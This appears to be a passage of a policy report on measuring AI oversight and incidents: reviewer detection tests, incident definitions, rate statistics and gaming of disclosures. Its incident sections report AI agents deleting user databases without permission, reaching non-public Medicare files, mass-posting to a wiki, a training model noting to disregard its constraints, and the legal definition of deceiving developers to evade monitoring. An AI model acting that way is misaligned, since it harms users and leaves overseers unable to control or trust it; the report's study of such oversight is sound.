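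California's new rules for autonomous vehicles, adopted on 28 April 2026, require data on system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). Some provisions took effect at once and others are being phased in. The proposed definition of hard braking is specific enough that two engineers with the same sensor data should get the same count. A car brakes hard if it slows by at least 3 metres per second, while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

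A human takeover now counts only when the driver responds to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. Someone still has to decide whether a takeover was precautionary, much as employers decide whether a layoff was due to AI. The narrower definition would also work poorly for office work. An AI system that rejects a valid insurance claim may be working as designed, so an insurer that counted only malfunctions would miss the errors its claims handlers are there to catch.

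### How often reviewers miss wrong advice

Researchers can measure *d* directly in experiments because they put the errors there themselves. The results vary widely, but some are alarming.

In an experiment reported in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

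Radiologists also make mistakes without AI, so not every mistake in such a study is due to deference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a cleaner measure of deference, recording people's judgements before they see the AI's output and counting how often they switch from a correct answer to a wrong AI suggestion. A company could do this for a sample of its decisions, though each of those decisions would take longer.

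The evidence of automation bias is weaker for professionals doing their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Experiments with volunteers may therefore make reviewers in general look worse than they are. It would be risky to rely on that, though, because the mammogram study tested specialists on the kind of image they are trained to read.

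*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checking AI-suggested labels were less likely to correct a wrong one when correcting it took extra work. If an insurer's handlers can approve a proposal with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it, the design of the form will lower *d*.

Repetition also seems to make people less likely to refuse dangerous requests, judging by Anthropic's August test. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which the system would never have run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had a reason to make manual approval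 look bad. The testers also weren't protecting their own code. Still, the choice of testers doesn't easily explain a drop of that size within a session.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that the kind of error mattered even more. Participants resolved 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. They also resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. A workforce's *d* therefore varies with which errors the AI makes, how tired the reviewers are and what they have just seen.

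### Planting known errors

A company could run the same kind of test on its own staff by slipping wrong proposals into their normal work and reporting the share they stop. Regulators already require such tests in other fields. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the tester already knows. The paper proposes a similar test for AI developers, where people review less than 0.01% of what internal AI agents do, and notes that no developer has published such a test for its human reviewers.

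Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest that banks and other financial firms test reviewers with planted errors as part of a standard description of each AI agent. They argue that if people approve an agent's actions as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states. Their draft also includes approval speed, edit and rejection rates, and quality checks on a sample of reviews.

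Suppose insurer B plants 200 wrong proposals over a year and its handlers stop 150, or 75%. It should also plant proposals it knows to be correct, because handlers who rejected everything would otherwise score 100%. With both results, the insurer can rearrange the override formula to estimate how often its AI is wrong:

*e* = (override rate − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

For B, that is 3% ÷ 75%, or 4%, so 1% of all proposals are wrong and uncaught. The override rate is nearly useless alone but becomes informative once the company knows *d* and *f*.

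The calculation is accurate only if handlers catch planted errors at the same rate as real ones. If insurer A planted blatant mistakes, its handlers might catch 75% of those but only 30% of real ones. A would then calculate an error rate of 4% with 1% uncaught, the same as B, when the true figures are 10% and 7%. Copying errors from past complaints and audits would make the test more realistic, but it would still leave out the kinds of errors that nobody noticed.

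Reviewers may also guess that they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real detection because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting errors more often makes this worse, but planting too few makes the result imprecise. With 200 planted errors, a score of 75% has a margin of about 6 percentage points. For a small team that sees only 20, the same score has a margin of about 19 points.

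Fake claims also take up staff time, since handlers have to process them and someone has to write them and make sure none gets through. A planted rejection that reached a real customer would be an AI incident caused by the company itself. Handlers may reasonably object if managers use the results to discipline individuals, and a team that fears the test will probably reject more correct proposals to be safe.

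Comparing companies is the hardest part. Hsu and colleagues explain that tests in a company's own systems are realistic but limit comparison, while tests under common conditions allow comparison but may not predict performance in real work. An insurance industry body could write a confidential set of wrong claims decisions for every insurer to use in a shared test, and each insurer could report its scores on both the shared test and its own. Reporting both scores would have to be compulsory, for the same reason as with the two figures for purchased electricity.

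| Metric | Validity | Comparability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs reviewed | Low: measures presence | Low until companies define an output alike | Low: staff can open files without reading them |
| Time per review | Low to moderate | Low: varies with the task and software | Low: staff can leave a file open |
| Override rate | Low unless *d* and *f* are known | Low: AI error rates differ | Low: trivial edits raise it |
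| Interventions per unit of use | Low: people intervene for many reasons | Low, as California found | Low: managers decide when staff step in |
| Share of planted errors stopped, with false alarms | Highest, if the errors resemble real ones | Moderate with a common set, low without | Moderate: depends on who writes the errors |

Human reviewers also have to stop errors in time. Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting the delay from an AI agent's action to an automatic alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. If a claims payment leaves the bank within a minute, a handler who spots the mistake an hour later is too late to prevent the loss. The insurer should therefore count a planted error as caught only if the handler stopped it before the payment would have gone out.

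## Counting AI incidents

If a claims handler approves an AI's wrong rejection and a customer doesn't get money she is owed, the insurer has had an AI incident, at least under a broad definition. Two insurers whose AI does equal harm can report very different numbers of incidents if they define incidents differently or if one looks harder for them. Luck also matters a great deal when the numbers are small. These problems are easy to miss because incidents are events that can be counted, which makes them look like the easiest of the three quantities to report.

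### What counts, and who has to report

The broadest current definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. An event that could plausibly have led to harm but didn't is an *AI hazard*. The framework's reporting form has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, and is open to anyone.

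EU law uses the narrower term *serious incident*. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use *critical safety incident*, which is narrower still.

| Rules | What counts | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of rights | Anyone | None | Voluntary |
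| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The system's provider | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure | Postponed in practice to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The model's provider | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for other serious harm, under a voluntary code | In force |
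| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force from January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the high-risk rules have been delayed, it has almost nothing to apply to yet. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance on the article as a draft. Companies have complained about the wording, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition of a serious incident vague or undefined.

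The texts of the two state laws, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), share a four-part definition. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A *catastrophic risk* comes true. This means a single event, such as a cyberattack by the model, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.
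- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Both laws apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A bank or hospital that rents such a model doesn't have to report anything under either law. EU law requires deployers that identify a serious incident with a high-risk system to tell the provider and then the authorities, but it doesn't require them to publish a count of incidents.

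### One event under four definitions

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire working databases without permission, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor.

| Rules | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Yes | Users suffered harm to their property |
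| EU AI Act | Not under Article 73; possibly under the rules for general-purpose models | A coding tool is not normally high-risk, and the Act doesn't define "serious" harm to property |
| California SB 53 | Almost certainly not | Nobody died or was hurt, and losses would have to exceed $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | Same definition, and not yet in force |

A company could therefore report this event as one incident or as none and be right both times.

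Whether the deletion counts as an incident also depends on factors unrelated to the model. If a user had a backup from an hour earlier, the deletion was a nuisance. If the database belonged to a hospital and a patient died because doctors couldn't see her allergies, it would be a serious incident anywhere, and California might treat it as a loss of control. The definitions depend mainly on consequences, except for the OECD's hazards and the states' rule on deception. That suits a regulator deciding where to send investigators, but it is less useful to a reader who wants to know how often a company's AI goes wrong, because some of the difference between companies' incident counts will come from their backups.

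None of these definitions would work unchanged in a bank's annual report. Nearly every deployer would report zero incidents under the state definitions, and the OECD's definition doesn't make clear whether a wrong balance counts as a harm if a customer notices it and the bank corrects it the same day. A standard for deployers would need a threshold as concrete as California's definition of hard braking. For instance, it might count any AI error that costs a customer more than €100 or takes more than five working days to correct.

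### Events, severity and exposure

An incident rate is the number of events divided by some measure of use, and it usually needs a separate account of how bad the events were.

Companies that agree on the definition of an incident can still count incidents differently. Suppose an update makes an insurer's AI reject 500 valid claims over three weeks. The insurer could report one incident, because the OECD's definition covers a "series of events", or 500, one for each customer. A company can easily report both the number of separate failures, which shows how often its systems went wrong, and the number of people affected, which shows how serious the failures were.

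Perset and colleagues grade severity as hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster, with optional figures for deaths, injuries and money lost. Reporting a separate count for each level lets readers judge how much worse one level is than another. Combining the levels into a single score requires choosing how many points each is worth, which is a value judgement like the choice of weights in an ESG rating. If an ordinary incident is worth 1 point and a serious incident 10, a company with one serious incident ties with a company that had 10 ordinary ones. If a serious incident is worth 20 points, the first company looks twice as bad as the second.

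*Exposure* is the amount of use that could have produced an incident, measured, for example, in queries answered, decisions made, customers served or hours of operation. Alder and Birch are two made-up insurers. Alder's AI mostly answers customers' questions, and Birch's mostly decides claims.

| | Alder | Birch | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 24 | 18 | |
| Queries answered | 12 million | 3 million | |
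| Claims decided | 300,000 | 600,000 | |
| Customers | 600,000 | 450,000 | |
| Incidents per million queries | 2 | 6 | Alder |
| Incidents per million decisions | 80 | 30 | Birch |
| Incidents per million customers | 40 | 40 | Neither |

Alder has a third as many incidents per query as Birch but almost three times as many per decision, so each insurer could publish an accurate rate that makes it look better than the other.

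The problem shrinks if each kind of incident has its own denominator. Suppose 12 of Alder's incidents and 6 of Birch's came from answering queries, and the other 12 at each came from deciding claims. Alder then has 1 incident per million queries, compared with 2 for Birch. For claims decisions, Alder has 40 incidents per million and Birch has 20. Knowing that Alder has the safer chatbot and Birch the safer claims system is more useful than a combined ranking.

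Aviation statisticians face a similar choice. Most accidents happen near take-off or landing, so a rate per flight hour makes airlines that fly long routes look safer, and statisticians often use accidents per million departures instead. AI has no such convention. The closest item on the OECD form is "breadth of deployment", an optional field with labels such as "pilot project" and "widespread deployment", which can't be used to calculate a rate. The two state laws don't require exposure data either.

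### Why rare events make poor league tables

Suppose two insurers each use AI to decide a million claims a year, and one reports 4 serious incidents and the other 9. The second insurer's rate is more than twice the first's, but the difference could be due to chance. If both had the same underlying risk, each of the 13 incidents would be equally likely to occur at either company, like 13 tosses of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 9, in either direction, would be about 27%. Statisticians usually want that chance to be below 5% before they conclude that the risks differ.

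If the insurers continued to have incidents at the same rate for three years, they would have 12 and 27, and a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But both would probably have replaced the AI system by then.

Ranking many companies makes the problem worse, because some are likely to have unusually low or high counts by chance. If 20 insurers each have a true average of 6 incidents a year, there is a 72% chance that at least one reports two or fewer in any one year, and an 83% chance that at least one reports 10 or more. A published ranking could easily make the best insurer look five times as safe as the worst, although all 20 have the same true average.

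A count of zero is even less informative. An insurer with no incidents in 10,000 decisions could still have a true rate of up to about 300 per million, well above Alder's rate of 40 per million for claims.

Safety managers have had this problem with workplace injuries. The usual American measure is the number of recordable injuries (roughly, those needing more than first aid) per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 people. Clients use it to choose contractors, and companies use it to set bonuses. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation in this rate was random. It found no discernible association between the rate and deaths, and concluded that using the rate to compare companies is statistically invalid in nearly every practical circumstance. For example,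 a contractor with 500 employees and 5 injuries in a year has a rate of 1.0, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3.

AI differs from construction in two ways, one that makes incident counts easier to compare and one that makes them harder to compare. A large insurer's AI makes millions of decisions, so minor errors may be common enough to compare properly after a single year. But AI incidents come in clusters, since one bad update can harm hundreds of people in an afternoon, and the coin-toss calculation treats incidents as independent. Clustering makes counts vary more than the calculation suggests, so 4 against 9 may be weaker evidence than the 27% implies.

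### The company that looks harder finds more

The number of incidents a company reports is the number that happened multiplied by the share it noticed. Suppose one insurer, Cedar, has 50 incidents in a year and notices 80% of them, while another, Maple, has 100 and notices 20%. Cedar reports 40 and Maple reports 20. Maple looks twice as safe as Cedar although it had twice as many incidents, even if neither company is hiding anything.

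Incident counts can also mislead when comparing one company across years. If Maple hires auditors, halves its incidents from 100 to 50, and raises the share it notices from 20% to 60%, its published count rises from 20 to 30. Its managers would have to explain to shareholders why the count rose 50% in a year when incidents fell by half, and some would prefer not to hire the auditors.

A company can estimate how many incidents it missed if it has two separate ways of finding them. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose customers' complaints reveal 30 incidents and a random audit reveals 20, with 6 on both lists. The audit found 6 of the 30 incidents that customers complained about, or a fifth, so its 20 are probably about a fifth of the total, which would be 100. The two methods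 together found 44, which leaves about 56 that neither found. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same obvious cases, which is likely, but a rough figure is still better than assuming that none were missed.

### Disclosure mandates and misleading claims

ESG reporting provides some evidence of this paradox. In *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct*, Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to misleading ESG claims after a country makes ESG disclosure compulsory. They used 99,661 yearly observations of 7,939 companies in 53 countries and took cases of misleading claims from RepRisk, a data firm that collects accusations by the media and campaigners. If mandates deter companies from making misleading claims, the number of cases should fall.

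After a mandate, a company's chance of an accusation in a given year rose by about 1.1 percentage points, from a baseline of 3.9%. The increase came soon after the rules took effect, and there was no sign of it beforehand.

Akyildirim and colleagues consider three explanations for the increase. Companies may have started to mislead more, outsiders may have become better at catching them, or the mandate may have changed how cases are recorded. The researchers can't observe lies that nobody caught, so they looked at where the increase occurred. It was concentrated among large companies and those that financial analysts follow, and it was stronger in countries with a freer press, more active civil society and better institutions. If companies were misleading more, one would expect the increase mainly where few people were watching. The increase was associated with government mandates but not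 with stock exchange rules. It also appeared among companies that had published reports before they were required to. Share prices fell further after accusations once disclosure was compulsory, especially when the accusations were easy to verify.

This makes better detection the most likely explanation. But if standardized figures had helped outsiders to check claims, a mandate on environmental reporting should have led mostly to accusations about environmental claims, and accusations rose in the other areas as well. The authors interpret this as closer scrutiny in general, which fits the results but suggests that the mandates worked partly by drawing attention to companies, not only by supplying numbers to check. The results also don't show that deterrence failed, since companies might have told fewer lies while outsiders caught a much larger share of them.

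An AI disclosure rule would probably have a similar effect. Incident counts would rise in the first few years, and critics of AI and critics of regulation could both misread the increase.

### What the 2026 disclosures add up to

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 come from developers rather than deployers, but they show that a company's published list can lag months behind the incidents. By mid-October, OpenAI had listed 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents on a public page. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June and that the company didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The four most recently disclosed cases all dated from June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September.

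The figure of 19 is the number of reports, and one report can cover many events. In one case, a model in training left itself notes to disregard its normal constraints 27 times (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Another kind of misbehaviour happened "many" times. OpenAI also chooses what to publish, since its framework is voluntary and the industry has no common standard.

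Outsiders sometimes reported incidents before companies did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says that in September researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, and that the company had not made the episode public. The episode could count as one incident, 17,000 or none. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that it doesn't fit neatly into any category in the EU's code for general-purpose models, because it caused no security breach or measurable harm.

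OpenAI's agents do not necessarily behave worse than those of a developer that has published two cases or none. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic, so its count could rise even if its models improve.

One of OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached "public and non-public files" (iTnews, *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*). This happened in June, but OpenAI didn't reveal it until September (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government now plans a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare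 breach*, 2026). OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay, since emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reveal delays in Canberra too.

Incidents discovered late can make the latest year look safer than it was. Australia's financial year ends on 30 June, so a company that had an incident in June but discovered it after publishing its report in August would truthfully have reported that it knew of none. A standard would need to assign each incident to the year it happened, ask for the date of discovery, and make companies restate earlier years.

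Anthropic's disclosures show that an incident count depends on which reports are included and what is counted. Between July and September 2026, the company disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. UK government testers reported a further case, which would bring the count to five. Counting misconfigurations instead might give fewer than four. If nobody died or was hurt and the damage stayed far below $1 billion, the first three parts of the California definition would not cover any of these cases. The fourth part requires deception, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

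### Press databases, regulators' files and aviation

People who count AI incidents today mostly use public databases. The OECD's monitor collects cases from news outlets chosen for their web traffic and uses software to label the cases. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, has people review each entry and covers near harms as well as harms.

Both databases are useful for discovering that a kind of harm exists. A hospital choosing a transcription tool, for example, can look up what has gone wrong with similar tools elsewhere. But they are bad for estimating how often a harm happens, because they contain what journalists found interesting. They may miss an AI system that underpays 3,000 claims but include a chatbot that insults a celebrity. Hazard counts are especially unreliable. When OpenAI warned that its future models could pose high cybersecurity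 risks, the monitor logged the warning as an AI hazard (OECD, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models*, 2025). A company that says less about its risks would generate fewer entries. Perset and colleagues want the monitor to accept reports from anyone, and expect this to make its data more representative.

Regulators will get better information but will share little of it. The California and New York laws both exempt incident reports from public records requests. California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary from January 2027 and New York's regulator from January 2028, but both summaries will combine cases and leave out names. Reports under the EU's code for general-purpose models also go to the authorities, not the public. Investors will therefore learn from these systems roughly how many critical incidents occurred, but not which companies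 had them.

Aviation makes the best case for keeping some incident reports confidential. Airlines in the United States must notify a federal board of accidents, and the board's investigators publish their findings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can also confidentially report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA removes names before sharing reports, and someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. People admit things to NASA that they would not put in a public document, and other crews learn from these reports. NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report.

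*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven features that distinguish reporting systems, starting with the policy goal. The goal should come first because a system that works well for one purpose can be useless for another.

| System | Good for | Poor for |
|---|---|---|
| Databases built from press reports | Finding new kinds of harm; examples for buyers and researchers | Rates, trends and rankings |
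| Mandatory reports to a regulator | Emergencies, investigations and enforcement | Comparing companies, if the reports stay secret |
| Confidential voluntary reports, as in aviation | Learning from near misses | Rates; holding anyone to account |
| Standardized figures in annual reports | Comparing frequent, minor incidents between similar companies | Near misses; rare disasters |

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) write in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that no operational criteria exist for deciding when one country's AI incident needs an international response.

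Near misses are the hardest to fit into an annual report. A claims handler who stops a wrong €50,000 payment has learned something useful to other insurers. But if her employer has to publish its number of near misses, it has a reason to discourage her from reporting this one. She would tell a confidential industry scheme more, so a public standard should probably leave near misses out.

### Figures a deployer could publish

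| Metric | Validity | Comparability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of incidents | Low: grows with use and with effort to find them | Low without a shared threshold | Low: falls if the company stops looking |
| Incidents per claim decided or query answered | Moderate, if detection is good | Moderate for the same use of AI and several years of data | Low to moderate: extra easy queries dilute it |
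| Serious incidents, each described | High for the events described | Low as a rate: too few events | Fairly high: victims and journalists may report them |
| Who found each incident, and how long it took | Moderate: shows detection, not safety | Moderate | Moderate: complaints leave records outside the AI team |

The last row is the least familiar and would add the most. Suppose Alder reports that, out of 300,000 claims decided, its AI wrongly rejected or underpaid 12 by more than the threshold, and that its own staff found nine of those in a median of six days. Birch reports 12 out of 600,000, but customers or journalists found 11 of them, after a median of four months. Birch's reported rate is half of Alder's. But if both insurers had the same underlying rate, Alder would have 12 or more of the 24 incidents about 7% of the time by chance, and Birch plainly isn't finding most of its own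 mistakes. An insurer pricing liability cover for the two companies would have good reason to charge Birch more.

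## How reported figures are gamed, and what outside checks can do

An insurer can lower its incident count by fixing its AI or by telling staff to log fewer complaints as AI errors. The second is cheaper, and a reader who sees only the count can't tell which the insurer did. Companies that report emissions have faced the same temptation for 25 years, and research on how they responded shows where AI figures would be least reliable.

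### What Goodhart's law says

This problem is usually called *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s. The money supply had kept a fairly stable relationship with prices and economic activity, but the relationship broke down when the authorities tried to use it to control prices and activity.

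A later and better-known version of Goodhart's law, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, goes too far: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to the blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Goodhart himself advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have thought that every target ruins its measure. Another post on the same blog, *goodhart as epistemologist*, gives the example of a thermostat, which targets a temperature without making temperature a worse measure of how warm the room is. On this reading, Goodhart's law is about proxies, figures that stand in for something nobody can observe directly.

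Oversight metrics are the most vulnerable to gaming because they are proxies. An override rate, for example, is used to infer how alert reviewers are. The number of claims handlers on a payroll is a direct count, but it also becomes a proxy when someone uses it to judge how much work AI has taken over.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a metric can fail under pressure. Applied to an insurer's AI, they look like this:

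- A regulator that rewards the insurer with the fewest incidents is partly rewarding luck.
- Reviewers who take two minutes over a file may catch more errors than those who take ten seconds, but that pattern won't continue up to an hour.
- Attentive reviewers take longer, but ordering inattentive ones to keep files open longer doesn't make them attentive.
- A manager whose bonus depends on a low incident count discourages staff from logging incidents.

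Only the manager is gaming the figure. The other problems would arise even if everyone were honest.

### Error, choice and gaming

Imagine that an insurer had 20 AI incidents in a year and reported 12.

| What happened to the other eight | What to call it |
|---|---|
| The tickets vanished when the insurer changed software | Honest error |
| The standard lets companies leave out incidents they correct within a day, and this insurer always does | Permitted choice |
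| The insurer worked out the total with and without those incidents, then picked the lower one | Gaming within the rules |
| Someone deleted the tickets | Fraud |

The published figure is 12 every time, and an outsider can't see the motive but can look for clues. Honest errors should make companies look worse as well as better, so if nearly all the errors in an industry make them look better, carelessness is a poor explanation. A company that chose its method for a good reason should also keep using it in a year when it gives a worse result.

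The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better record-keeping reduces errors and penalties deter fraud, but neither stops a company from picking whichever permitted method makes its figures look best. A standard can stop that by removing the choice, or by making companies choose a method before the year begins and keep to it.

### Leaving categories out

Klaaßen and Stoll (2021), in *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints*, recalculated the emissions of 56 large technology companies from their 2019 disclosures. The companies' own reports added up to 360 million tonnes, and the recalculated total was 751 million. All of the difference was in scope 3, and it had three sources:

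- Half the companies gave a lower scope 3 figure in their own reports than they gave to CDP, an organization that collects climate questionnaires from companies on behalf of investors.
- Of 380 figures for single categories of scope 3, 15% covered only part of the category, such as some means of transport but not others for business travel.
- Companies left out 282 relevant categories altogether. For example, 43% gave no figure for the use of the products they sell.

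The median company's total quadrupled after the correction. One company's total rose by 0.06% and another's grew 185-fold, so readers couldn't have corrected the published figures by multiplying them all by the same number.

Much of this wasn't gaming, because Scope 3 reporting was voluntary and many companies lacked data from their suppliers. The method also tends to produce high totals, because Klaaßen and Stoll filled gaps with the median for similar companies, treated a category as relevant unless the company stated that it had no such emissions, and never adjusted a figure downwards. The gap between companies' own reports and their answers to CDP, roughly a third of the total, is harder to excuse because the companies had already calculated the missing numbers.

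The companies had a reason to tell CDP more than they put in their own reports. CDP published their scores but not the emissions behind them, and shared the full answers only with investors. So a company could earn a good public score with a thorough answer while publishing a smaller figure in its own report. Following a standard didn't reliably prevent omissions. Among software companies, those that reported in accordance with GRI's standards omitted more than the others, but among hardware companies they omitted less.

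A bank could do the same with AI by reporting its chatbot's incidents and leaving out those in lending, or by telling shareholders about three incidents and its liability insurer about 30. A standard could list the main uses of AI and require companies to enter a number, "none", or "not counted" with the reason for each. Klaaßen and Stoll suggest obliging companies to match the emissions data in their reports to what they disclose elsewhere. That rule would also suit AI incidents and would cost little. If an insurer or regulator defines incidents differently, the bank could publish a line explaining the difference.

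### Buying a better figure

Under the market-based method, a factory can report zero emissions from electricity by buying renewable energy certificates. Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, examined 115 companies with climate targets. Between 2015 and 2019, the companies' combined emissions from purchased electricity appeared to fall fast enough to meet the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but without the cuts they claimed through certificates, the decline was too slow. If the trend continued, 42% of the cuts they had promised in this category would not happen.

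That conclusion depends on earlier research suggesting that companies' certificate purchases rarely lead anyone to build more wind or solar power. The purchases might do so in a market where certificates were scarce and expensive. The companies were also following the rules, so buying certificates is a permitted choice unless a company describes the purchase as a cut in emissions.

A company could pay to improve the figures it reports about AI. One of the four numbers in the federal bill on AI and jobs is how many people an employer is retraining because of AI. An insurer that laid off 40 claims handlers could enrol 40 other employees in a two-hour online course and announce that it had retrained one person for each person it displaced. It could also pay a contractor a few cents per file to click "approve", then report that people review all of its AI's decisions.

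GHG Protocol advises companies to report its planned new statements separately and never subtract one from another. The same rule would work for AI disclosures. Layoffs would stay on their own line however much the company spent on retraining courses. The retraining line should count results, such as how many retrained people had jobs six months later.

### Selling or outsourcing the activity

Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, tracked sales of polluting plants in the United States. Companies under environmental pressure sold plants to buyers under less pressure, often their own suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners. Pollution did not fall after the sales, but the sellers received higher ESG ratings and had lower compliance costs. A company can have ordinary reasons for selling a plant, but the choice of buyers suggests that many of these sellers wanted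 to keep access to the plant's output while removing its emissions from their own totals.

An insurer could keep job losses to AI out of its own figures by first moving staff to a contractor. Say it has 1,000 claims handlers and transfers 400 of them in January. By December, the contractor has replaced 150 of them with AI. The insurer's payroll shows 600 handlers from February onwards and no layoffs.

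Carbon accounting offers a partial remedy. Under the GHG Protocol, a company that sells or outsources an operation recalculates the emissions of its base year, the year against which it measures progress, as though the operation had never been part of its direct emissions. The change then doesn't look like a cut. Applied to jobs, this method would prevent a false trend but would also remove the 400 people from the figures. A better rule would have the insurer keep reporting them on its contractor line for as long as it buys the service, so that readers see the number fall from 400 to 250. If the insurer sells the whole business to an unrelated company, the buyer should take over the reporting.

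### Working only on what counts

Since 2010, large industrial sites in the United States have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions to the EPA, which publishes them. Sites that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year are mostly exempt. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that power plants that had to report cut their emission rates by 7%. But companies that owned both reporting and exempt plants shifted emissions between them in ways that lowered the published figures.

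To game a figure on human oversight, a company would move its best reviewers to the departments it has to report on. For example, if an insurer had to publish the share of planted errors its staff stop in claims, but not in complaints, it would move its most experienced reviewers to claims.

| Department | AI errors a year | Caught before the move | Caught after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 400 | 300 | 340 |
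| Complaints | 400 | 300 | 220 |
| Both | 800 | 600 | 560 |

The published rate rises from 75% to 85%, but the insurer as a whole catches 40 fewer errors. The insurer hasn't lied, and the claims department did improve.

An outsider could choose which department to test, at random and without notice, so that the insurer would gain much less from moving people around. Thresholds cause a similar problem, since a rule that counts only errors above €100 gives a company little reason to care about one that costs a customer €95. A regulator could check for an unusually large number of errors just under €100, which would suggest that staff were adjusting the amounts.

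### Conflicts of interest among raters

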